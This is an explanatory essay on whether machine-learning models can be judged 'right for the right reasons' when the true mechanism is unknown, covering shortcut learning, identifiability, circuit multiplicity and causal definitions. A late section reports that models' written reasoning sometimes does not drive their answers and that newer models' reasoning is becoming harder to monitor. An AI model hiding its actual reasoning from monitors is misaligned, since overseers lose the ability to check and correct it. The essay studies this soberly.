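# Is "right for the right reasons" well defined when no one knows the true mechanism?

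## What it means to be right for the right reasons

In machine learning, a model is right for the right reasons if its answers are correct and it reaches them in a sound way. An unsound method can also produce correct answers. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century.

The horse Hans gave his answers by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had examined him, told a newspaper that nobody was using trainers' tricks of the usual kind. Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then questioned Hans both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. *Clever Hans*, Pfungst's book on the case, reports that the horse read numerals from cards correctly in 98% of tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when he did not. For sums, the horse's owner, Mr. von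 Osten, whispered one number into his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the totals.

With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to the questioner's posture. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward a little after asking, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could call this the wrong way to do sums because he knew the right way, which does not depend on how the questioner moves.

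Medical imaging supplied a modern counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so anyone who knew only where a film came from could guess well. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was almost always right, and one of the things it picked up was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The evidence about the pneumonia network is less direct, though retellings sometimes attribute the token to it. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On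 new films from the same two systems, the network scored 0.931, while sorting the films by hospital system alone scored 0.861. On films from a third system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal relied heavily on "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an even odder result, a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of speech recordings.

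### Where the phrase comes from

*Right for the Right Reasons*, by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, introduced the phrase to machine learning in 2017. They define a model as right for the right reasons if its decision rules generalize well to new data and agree with what experts in the field know about the problem. To train such models, they proposed penalizing the use of inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant.

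One of their tests used pictures of handwritten digits with a small gray square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right and 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on test pictures without squares. The researchers knew the square was a bad reason because they had added it themselves.

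"Right for the Right Reasons" also considers the harder case, in which nobody can say in advance what the right reasons are. It proposes training a series of models that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs, then letting an expert choose among them. This works if the expert can recognize a right reason on sight. In a science where experts don't yet know what produces the outcome, it is unclear how they would choose.

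### Mechanism, model and explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish three things involved in judgments about reasons. The mechanism is the process in the world that produces the outcome, including how that process would respond to interference. The model's computation, which is its reason, consists of the parts of the input and the operations on them that actually produce its answer. The explanation is the account people give of the model, which may be a sentence, a list of important inputs or a colored map laid over an image.

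A model is reliable when its predictions match the outcomes. An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what the model does, and plausible when people find it convincing. Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly, and he had experiments to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, by closing his nose and mouth or muffling the horse's ears, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he let it through, all 28 were right. But Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers even when he did not speak the question inwardly, so von Osten's explanation was not faithful, though he found it plausible.

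To judge whether a model is right for the right reasons, we have to compare its computation with the true mechanism. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Neither compares the model with the mechanism, and Oh and Jin argue that combining them does not either.

### Shortcuts, confounders and interventions

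A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, whether or not people have a name for it. The metal token is a feature, and so is a trace of image compression too faint for any radiologist to notice. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the data at hand but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) instead uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those in the real world.

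A confounder is a third factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, making them correlate. In the pneumonia case, it was the hospital system. Each system had its own way of marking films, mix of patients, and threshold for labeling a film as pneumonia, so the marks correlated with the disease although neither affected the other. In machine-learning papers, "confounder" often refers to the shortcut itself, a usage that the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against.

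An environment is a setting that data come from, such as one hospital or one country. Indiana was a new environment for the pneumonia network. A drop in performance in a new environment is a warning, but it can have many causes. For example, all the Indiana films came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

An intervention gives firmer evidence. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, as in an experiment, instead of observing whatever value it happens to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a family of philosophical theories that define causes as things one can manipulate to change their effects. The cue Pfungst found was a cause in this sense. He could make the horse respond at will by giving the cue, and when he suppressed it, the horse answered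 wrongly.

Zech and colleagues similarly altered their training data. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two systems several times, changing only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When 5% of patients in each system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new films from the two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital system to predict pneumonia, since their scores fell sharply in Indiana only when pneumonia rates differed between the two systems.

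### Whether there is a fact, and whether anyone can find it

People who ask whether a model has the right reason may be asking whether there is a fact about which reason is right, whether anyone can discover that fact, or whether the answer depends on what the model is for. Not knowing the true mechanism affects these three questions very differently.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, recalls the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells, stagnant water and crowding did predict outbreaks in the nineteenth century, and the everyday evidence fitted the miasma theory and the germ theory about equally well. If someone in 1850 had built a model that forecast outbreaks from smells, nobody could have shown at the time whether smell was a right reason or a shortcut. But microbes were already infecting people, so there was a fact about whether the model was right for the right reasons,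 even though nobody could yet establish it.

Even the loss of knowledge was only partial. McCormick calls a question about a mechanism identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. In 1850, the question of whether clearing away the sewage would help was close to identified, since both theories implied that it would. The theories implied different answers about removing only the smell, so that question was not close to identified.

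Not knowing the mechanism implies that there is no right reason only if we add a further premise, such as that nothing in the world favors one candidate over another. This premise holds for a set of tiny colored images that Ross and colleagues made. Every image in one class had four corners of the same color and three differently colored pixels at the top, while images in the other class had neither feature. Their network always learned the corner rule until they penalized it, and then it learned the top-row rule. Neither rule is more right than the other, because the researchers built the classes out of both, and they could be sure of this only because they had built the classes themselves. Nobody can be that sure about a disease, so the premise needs its own argument in each case.

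Whether a reason is right also depends on the purpose of the prediction, even when the mechanism is known. Ross and colleagues retell the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to the hospital and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given patients with asthma better care from the start, so fewer of them came back. The link between asthma and lower risk is a bad basis for deciding whom to treat first, but a good one for forecasting how many beds the hospital will need next month under its present practices.

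Chest tubes make the point in another way. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues note that features like this, which reflect common medical practice, may hold up in hospital after hospital and still be of little clinical use. Patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung do not have the tube yet. (How far current models rely on it is less certain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found patterns consistent with its use in a medical image-and-text model, but also found tubes in three of five images they inspected whose labels said there were none.)

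Once someone has fixed the purpose, whether relying on asthma or a chest tube serves that purpose is still a question of fact, not taste.

### What researchers object to in a correlation

In practice, researchers draw these distinctions more loosely. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious, which in statistics means "not causal". They found 713 papers by searching for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", screened a random 200 and kept 49. They added 16 from the bibliographies and identified four senses of a bad correlation in this first sample of 65. They then sorted the rest of the papers into the same four categories, allowing a paper to fall into more than one, for a final sample of 287.

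| What is wrong with the correlation | Papers, of 287 |
|---|---|
| It does not generalize to unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| A human would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal, in the formal sense | 12 (4%) |

The number in the last row is surprisingly small for a term whose textbook meaning is causal. The search words probably lowered it somewhat, since they would miss work on causal inference that never mentions shortcuts or spurious correlations. Bell and Wang also give a practical explanation, which is that most models learn from a fixed snapshot of data, where nobody can intervene. A correlation that is not causal may still be useful. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well, although making the night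 brighter would not raise the tide.

The more popular senses also have gaps. Calling a correlation irrelevant requires a specified task, and saying that it does not generalize requires a list of the environments that matter, because no correlation holds in every conceivable environment. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely supply this list. Calling a correlation harmful is an objection to how it is used, even if the correlation is real. For example, abusive posts often mention minority groups, but a filter that relies on this will block innocent posts about those groups.

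Three criteria come closer to defining a right reason. Under the causal criterion, a reason is right if the feature the model uses is a cause of the outcome. Under the counterfactual criterion, a reason is right if the model's answer would change if and only if the relevant facts changed. Under the human-agreement criterion, a reason is right if competent people would give or accept it for the same answer.

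A pneumonia diagnosis that rests on the metal token fails the causal, counterfactual and human-agreement criteria, which makes the case persuasive to everybody but a poor guide to harder ones. The criteria give different results for the imaginary model of 1850, which forecasts outbreaks from smell. It fails the causal criterion because smell did not cause the outbreaks, and the counterfactual criterion because its forecast would not change if the water were contaminated but odorless. But it meets the human-agreement criterion of its time, because many competent physicians would have readily accepted its reason. Under that criterion, ignorance of the mechanism affects whether a reason actually is right, so smell was a right reason in 1850 and stopped being one when medical opinion changed.

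## Why accurate predictions and a faithful explanation are not enough

A scientist who uses machine learning to study something unknown usually has a record of how often the model was right and an explanation of what the model relies on. For example, a model might predict a disease almost perfectly, and a faithful explanation might show that it relies on the texture of the lung's outer edge. Oh and Jin argue that the scientist still can't infer that this texture has something to do with the disease, and that neither better predictions nor better explanations would justify the inference.

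Oh and Jin set out the argument with three functions. The phenomenon *f* turns circumstances into outcomes, the model *h* is trained to fit those outcomes, and some method *E* computes the explanation *g* from the model, so *g* = *E*(*h*). Reliability compares *h* with the outcomes of *f* and gives the scientist some reason to believe the next prediction. Faithfulness compares *g* with *h*, so it is a fact about software. But the scientist wants to know the structure of *f*, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organization. That structure is not an input to either comparison, so a different structure with the same outcomes would have given the same results.

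Ordinary shortcuts make this point harder to see, because more testing tends to expose them. For example, the pneumonia network did worse in Indiana, and the COVID-19 networks in Oh and Jin's opening case did worse at new hospitals. The argument depends on two cases that no amount of testing would expose.

### A confounder that never fails

Staff may position ill and healthy patients differently for an X-ray. In the COVID-19 study, part of this positioning correlated with the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets, so a network trained on one could rely on it and still pass a test on the other. Oh and Jin ask what would follow if such a relationship held in every population anyone could test.

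Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients, 300 of whom are ill. All 300 have a lung lesion and lie slightly turned on the table, perhaps because nurses prop up patients who feel weak. The other 700 have no lesion and lie flat. One model predicts illness when it detects a lesion, and the other when it detects a turned posture.

| Lesion | Posture | Patients | Lesion model | Posture model |
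|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Turned | 300 | Ill | Ill |
| No | Flat | 700 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Yes | Flat | 0 | Ill | Healthy |
| No | Turned | 0 | Healthy | Ill |

Both models get all 1,000 patients right, so any score computed from their answers is the same for both. The scores would match even if they weren't perfect. If the hospital had recorded the wrong diagnosis for 20 patients, for example, both models would lose the same 20 points. Having many patients doesn't help either. Someone who starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be reading the lesion or the posture could compare how probable each of its answers is under the two hypotheses. The ratio is 1 for every patient, so the product over all 1,000 patients is also 1, and the odds stay even.

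If lesion and posture do not always occur together at another hospital, the posture model will fail there and the staff will discover that it relied on an ordinary shortcut. If they do, the two models will agree again and the test will not distinguish them. More data therefore rules out only the proxies that fail somewhere.

A single patient with a lesion who lies flat would distinguish the two models, since one would call him ill and the other healthy. By assumption no such patient ever turns up, so researchers have to seek out or create such a case. Oh and Jin describe two ways to do this. Researchers can edit an image to add the lesion while keeping the posture fixed, or they can find a ward that positions every patient identically, so that posture no longer follows the diagnosis. Either way, they need knowledge that the test records don't contain, namely which change to an image amounts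 to a change in the disease, or where posture doesn't follow the diagnosis.

One patient is enough here only because the example has two candidate models. A third model that answers "ill" when either sign is present would also call the flat patient ill. Telling it apart from the model that relies on the lesion requires a patient from the table's last row, turned but without a lesion. The number of missing combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If ten yes-or-no features always coincide, nobody has observed the other 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 combinations.

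A faithful explanation would show which of the two models the hospital has. Any doctor would then reject the one that reads posture, but only because of what doctors already know about lungs. Without that knowledge, the explanations would accurately show that one model reads pattern A and the other pattern B, but not which pattern belongs to the disease. The deliberately produced patient would still show which pattern a model reads, but to judge whether it is the right one, somebody would have to establish whether he was ill without relying on either pattern.

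### A perfect predictor with the wrong structure

Oh and Jin's remaining case has no confounder. It compares two models that both agree with the phenomenon on every possible input. One computes its answers through the same internal structure as the phenomenon, while the other uses a different structure.

Suppose a snowdrift grows by 1 cm on the first day, 2 cm on the second and so on, reaching 55 cm after ten days. One model adds up the daily amounts. Another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the number of days, and the two agree for every *n*. A faithful explanation of the second model would describe a multiplication followed by a halving, but neither step corresponds to anything in how the drift grows. This difference matters when someone intervenes. If a neighbor shovels off the fourth day's snow, we can drop the 4 from the sum and get 51, but the formula has no step that corresponds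 to the fourth day.

Both models are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. Oh and Jin argue that a scientist who happens to have the model that matches the world has been lucky, even though what she reads in its explanation is true. A colleague with the other model has equally good evidence, reasons in the same way and ends up believing something false. The evidence therefore cannot be what justifies the first scientist's belief, since it would be just as strong if her belief were false.

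This argument is about what we can know. It assumes that there is a fact about which model shares the phenomenon's structure, because otherwise the colleague could not be wrong about it. So the argument doesn't challenge the idea of a right reason, but it rules out one way of checking whether a model has one.

### Two replies

A reliabilist, who holds that a dependable process is enough to justify a belief, could object that a model only needs to track the phenomenon. Oh and Jin agree about predictions, since someone can be justified in believing a forecast without knowing why it works. They disagree only about claims of mechanism. They also accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how the phenomenon might work, if existing theory or a possible experiment gives some reason to take the suggestion seriously. We cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the suggestion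 is a promising hypothesis or an artifact of the training data.

In ordinary statistics, too, the wrong model sometimes predicts better than the right one. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, explains this by breaking down the expected squared error. Apart from random noise, it equals the square of the model's bias plus its variance, which is how much its predictions change from one training sample to another. Suppose a correct model has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, while an oversimplified one has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. The oversimplified model has the lower error, 5 against 9. Many methods introduce such bias on purpose, for example by pushing most of a model's weights to zero, and they tend to produce simple models whether or not the world is simple. Very large neural networks often avoid this tradeoff, but their structure is then too complicated to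 read as an explanation.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared models of neural activity in a simulated zebrafish, where the true mechanism is known. When the models had to predict activity from past activity alone, standard measures of prediction error could not single out the true mechanistic model. A crude baseline that predicted no change in activity had low error because steady sensory input was sustaining the activity.

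The second reply to Oh and Jin is to build the structure into the model. If designers allow only models whose parts and connections match those of the phenomenon, a faithful explanation of the model will also describe the phenomenon. Oh and Jin grant this, but point out that the designers asserted the structure when they chose the architecture. They did not discover it from the model's accurate predictions or from a faithful explanation. The constraint also applies only down to a certain level of detail. It can make the model's predictions depend on the lesion and not on posture without determining how the model measures the lesion, and at that lower level the model may again work quite differently from the world. Designers could specify every detail by hand, but then they would have nothing left to discover from the model.

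This objection to building in causal assumptions is weaker than it sounds. Scientists always bring assumptions, and if these are true, the constrained model does have the right parts in the right order. But the assumptions are hard to check in practice. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) discusses models that combine equations for a known mechanism with a flexible learned term. When researchers fit both together, the learned term can compensate for whatever the equations get wrong, so a good fit no longer tests the equations.

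### The set of mechanisms that fit

McCormick states the problem mathematically. Scientists seldom observe the drivers of a process, *S*, so they rely on proxies, *X*, which the drivers produce through measurement. A mechanism, *M*, consists of how the drivers behave and how they give rise to the measurements. With unlimited data of one kind, scientists could know the distribution of the proxies, *P*(*X*), exactly, but many different mechanisms could have produced that distribution. McCormick writes the set of these mechanisms as 𝓜(*P*(*X*)).

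A question *q* is identified if its answer, *q*(*M*), is the same for every mechanism *M* left in the set after the stated assumptions have narrowed it. It is partially identified if the answers differ but stay within known bounds. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the set includes one mechanism in which the lesion produces the disease and another in which lying turned produces it. "Will the next turned patient have a lesion?" has the same answer under both mechanisms, but "Would removing the lesion cure the patient?" has different answers.

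In McCormick's first two propositions, the drivers come in separate blocks, and each block has its own measurements. These conditions should be favorable, and in Proposition 1 the measurements are also free of noise and lose no information. Even so, the data determine each block only up to a relabeling of its values, and if the blocks are unlabeled, the data don't determine their order either. For example, the same data could come from a driver with values 1, 10 and 100 or from its logarithm, with values 0, 1 and 2, if the assumed measuring process changes to compensate. Proposition 2 shows that the ambiguity remains when the measurements are noisy, at least if the noise in each block is independent of the noise in the others.

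Chemists who describe an acid by its pH, a logarithmic scale, are describing the same acid as chemists who use concentrations. The relabeling in these two results likewise changes only whether an effect counts as linear, or what it means to raise the driver by one unit, and such questions have answers only once someone has chosen the variables. The results do not show that unlimited data would leave two rival causes, such as a lesion and a posture, both possible.

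Proposition 3 takes that situation as its premise. If two mechanisms in the set give different answers to *q*, any procedure that uses the data to return one answer has an error rate of at least one half under at least one of them. The data have the same distribution under both mechanisms, so under both the procedure gives the first answer with the same probability *p*₁ and the second with the same probability *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ sum to at most 1, the two error rates, 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂, average at least one half, and so at least one of them is one half or more. For instance, always answering "lesion" is never wrong if the lesion is the cause and always wrong if it isn't. By a corollary, the bound is the same for every sample size.

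McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Crossing hybrid plants with each other gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory explains the ratio by hereditary factors that each parent passes on. A deliberately silly rival treats shape and color as two coin flips, each giving the dominant trait three quarters of the time. Since ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, it predicts the same ratio, and counting more peas from that cross would never refute it. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant does refute it, because about a quarter of the peas are of each kind, as Mendel's theory predicts, while the rival still predicts 9:3:3:1.

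Neural networks had the same difficulty. McCormick trained 60 small networks on a simulation of the first cross only and tested them on the second. On average, the best of them assigned nearly half the probability to round yellow. Networks that were also trained on other crosses, with labels identifying each cross, assigned each kind between 24% and 26%. This is a fairly modest success, since their training data included the second cross. It shows that the right data can improve the predictions, but it is no evidence that the networks had learned how heredity works.

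Language models add a risk that McCormick calls narrative collapse. When the evidence fits several incompatible mechanisms, a model may write one fluent story, which readers tend to think is better supported than it is. Scientists do this too, but much more slowly. Listing several factors does not fix this unless the list also shows which mechanisms exclude each other, what each one assumes, and what evidence would distinguish them. Conversation can make the problem worse, because a model that gives one mechanism early on may elaborate on it in later replies instead of returning to the alternatives. McCormick does not measure how often any of this happens, but expects the rate to vary with the model, the prompt and the task.

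The remedy is to state which mechanisms or answers still fit, as McCormick asks. "When Everyone Can Build a Model" makes a similar proposal for equations whose parameters the data do not determine. Different parameter values can give nearly identical predictions within the observed range and very different ones outside it, for example at a high dose of a drug. Researchers should then report the range of predicted responses to the dose they care about, since choosing any single set of values would be arbitrary.

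McCormick's third proposition, like Oh and Jin's argument, is only about limits on what people can know. One of the mechanisms in the set may well be the true one, as with the imaginary forecaster of 1850.

### Whether the model has a single reason

Oh and Jin assume for the sake of argument that the explanation is faithful, but in practice researchers often can't be sure of that. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, note that there is usually no known correct explanation to check it against. Researchers can compare several explanation methods, but the methods may all agree and still be wrong. Schuster and Boge therefore want each method to give consistent results across related cases before its agreement with the others counts as evidence, and they add that such consistency is not sufficient.

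A more serious possibility is that the model has no single reason to find. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, often looks for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

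The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for 45,543 readings in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and swapped values inside the network to find places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

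Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Anyone can describe completely what these networks compute by listing the weights and following the arithmetic. But people can extract more than one simpler algorithm from that arithmetic. McCormick's notion of an identified question is useful here too. Whether the "exclusive or" network's answer depends on both inputs is identified, because every valid explanation implies that it does. However, in one explanation the network may first check whether either input is true and then rule out the case where both are. In another,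 it may check whether the first input is true and the second false, check the reverse, and combine the results. Which of these the network "really" does is not identified, even with full access to the network.

This at least partly threatens the concept of a right reason. If the phenomenon itself works in the first of these ways, then the network works as the phenomenon does under one valid description and differently under another, and current standards give no reason to prefer either description. This does not threaten claims about which features the model uses, because researchers can change the posture in an image and see whether the answer changes without choosing among circuits.

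One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. They also consider stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every internal state, including those that a circuit leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, an approach that counts a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. One task uses sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has an internal variable that records the order of the names. To test whether the network implements this algorithm,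 researchers run the network on one sentence, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from its run on another sentence, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

Researchers need a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables to know which part to replace. They usually require this map to be linear, which roughly means it can rotate the state but not bend it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. In their experiments on the sentence task, nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement between the algorithm and untrained language models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm, though less closely, to small trained models that could not perform the task.

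Here the agreement that the researchers credit to the network comes from the map. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and its construction amounts to extreme overfitting. But the experiments scored the maps on sentences held out from training, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the results. In another task, however, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% agreement with every map tested, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps not being powerful enough. And linear maps came close to perfect agreement on the sentence task only for a fully trained model that could perform it.

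So saying that a network implements an algorithm means very little until someone limits how complicated the map between them may be. If networks store information linearly, allowing only linear maps reflects how they work and makes the claim meaningful again. But several studies suggest that networks sometimes store information nonlinearly, and in that case Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the limit.

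Work on pretrained language models suggests that the problem extends beyond toy models, but its extent is unclear. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent within a task but largely the same across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent within it.

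Whether several circuits mean several reasons depends on what the circuits do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits can carry out the same mechanism, in which case the choice between them hardly matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined circuits produced by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a single published circuit. But since the differences came from the analysts' choices, this result mainly shows that the methods are unreliable. The model may still have one reason that these methods fail to recover.

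Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. Networks had looked tangled because single neurons responded to things as unrelated as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) attributes this to weak tools and fixable flaws in early architectures, and reports that with ordinary improvements 99–100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer become easy to interpret. If this holds up, much of the difficulty came from ignorance. Readable neurons still do not guarantee a unique explanation, because several groups of them may each be enough to produce the same answer.

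### Whether stated reasoning produces the answer

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems like a much easier way to learn their reasons. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the written steps lead to the answer. They replaced the steps with random ones, kept everything else the same, and measured how much accuracy fell.

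| Model and task | Own steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-4 needed its steps to multiply but hardly used them to add. When the researchers kept its addition steps and inserted a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong number, accuracy fell to 82.6%. The addition steps were therefore closer to a commentary on an answer the model had reached some other way. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, depended on its steps in every task they tried, though its accuracy on one logic test fell only from 80.7% to 74.0%. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthened the link between steps and answer, while training a model to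 imitate a stronger model's reasoning did not.

The test can miss causes. GPT-4 may have two ways of adding, one that uses the steps and one that doesn't, so removing either makes little difference. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking before its steps, and replacing that passage with random text barely changed its accuracy. But the researchers left the steps in place, so the thinking may still have mattered by shaping them. Even when the steps do cause the answer, they may leave out something else that influenced it.

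These results concern what people can learn from a model's text. A model whose written steps don't affect its answer still computes that answer in some definite way. Its reason may be good or bad, but the text is poor evidence of which.

That evidence may be getting poorer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly. Over the past year, the team has shifted from seeking a full account of how networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its new priorities include finding out what a model was "thinking"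 when it misbehaved. This question is narrower than asking what complete algorithm the model uses, and it may have a clear answer even when the broader question does not.

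## Causes as the right reasons

Under the causal criterion, a model has the right reason if the feature it uses is a cause of the outcome. This criterion can apply even when the mechanism is unknown, because a common definition of cause in statistics and causal inference doesn't require knowing how a cause produces its effect.

### What makes something a cause

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. A small one for an infection might be:

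*y* = *x* + *e*

*r* = *s*·*y* + *u*

Here *x* is how much of a microbe the patient took in, *y* is how severe the illness becomes, and *r* is the reading of a blood test that responds to severity. The number *s* is the strength of that response, which may vary between laboratories, and *e* and *u* are noise. We measure each variable from its average, so values can be negative, and assume *x*, *e* and *u* are independent and each have variance 1.

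These equations have a direction that ordinary algebra lacks. To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace its equation with the value we have chosen and leave the other equations unchanged. Raising a patient's exposure by one unit raises severity by one. Tampering with the blood test so that it reads one unit higher does not change severity, because *r* does not appear in the equation for *y*. Exposure is therefore a cause of severity and the reading is not. Someone looking only at correlations would probably conclude the opposite, because when *s* is 1, severity has a correlation of 0.82 with the reading and only 0.71 with exposure.

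The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best-known advocate of this approach. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account defines an intervention without equations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* must take full control of *X*, must not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*, must not result from something that affects *Y* by such a route, and must leave *Y*'s other causes unchanged. *X* is a cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*.

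These conditions rule out some familiar mistakes, such as thinking that a falling barometer causes a storm. If someone checks the weather before setting the needle by hand, low readings will still precede storms. But the weather then influences both the setting and the storm, so setting the needle is not an intervention. Patients who take a worthless pill may also recover because they expect to. Handing out the pill then affects recovery through their expectations rather than through the drug, so their recovery does not show that the drug is a cause.

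"Cause" can still mean either a total cause or a direct cause. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points directly but also makes patients retain salt, which raises it by 6. Giving the drug would not change blood pressure, so the drug is not a total cause of it. But the drug is a direct cause, because it would lower patients' blood pressure if we held their salt level fixed. A model that uses the salt level can therefore correctly use the drug too, even though the drug has no overall effect.

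### Why the definition survives ignorance

Woodward's definition doesn't depend on how *X* changes *Y*, or on whether anybody knows. A trial can establish that a new drug works while its mechanism is completely unknown, if a coin toss decides which patients get the drug and they can't tell which pill they have. The definition also doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene. The moon's gravity causes the tides because a different pull would produce different tides. Nobody can move the moon, but the theory of gravity lets us work out how the tides would differ.

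The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the definition cannot reduce causes to anything more basic, since intervening is itself a way of causing something. But researchers can still apply the definition without circular reasoning. To check whether a change in *X* was an intervention, they need to know about other causal relations, such as what produced the change, but not whether *X* affects *Y*. If they had to know that first, they could never learn it from an experiment.

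The definition also distinguishes mechanisms that fit the same observations. Suppose *Y* = *X* + *U* and *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *V*, where *U* and *V* are noise. Substituting for *Y* gives *Z* = 2*X* + *W*, where *W* = *U* + *V*. Both versions have the same solutions, so they fit every observation equally well. But an intervention that raises *Y* by one also raises *Z* by one if the original equation for *Z* describes the mechanism, and leaves *Z* unchanged if the rewritten one does. The question of which equation describes the mechanism has an answer, even though, in McCormick's terms, observations of *X*, *Y* and *Z* do not identify it.

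### Finding causes through invariance

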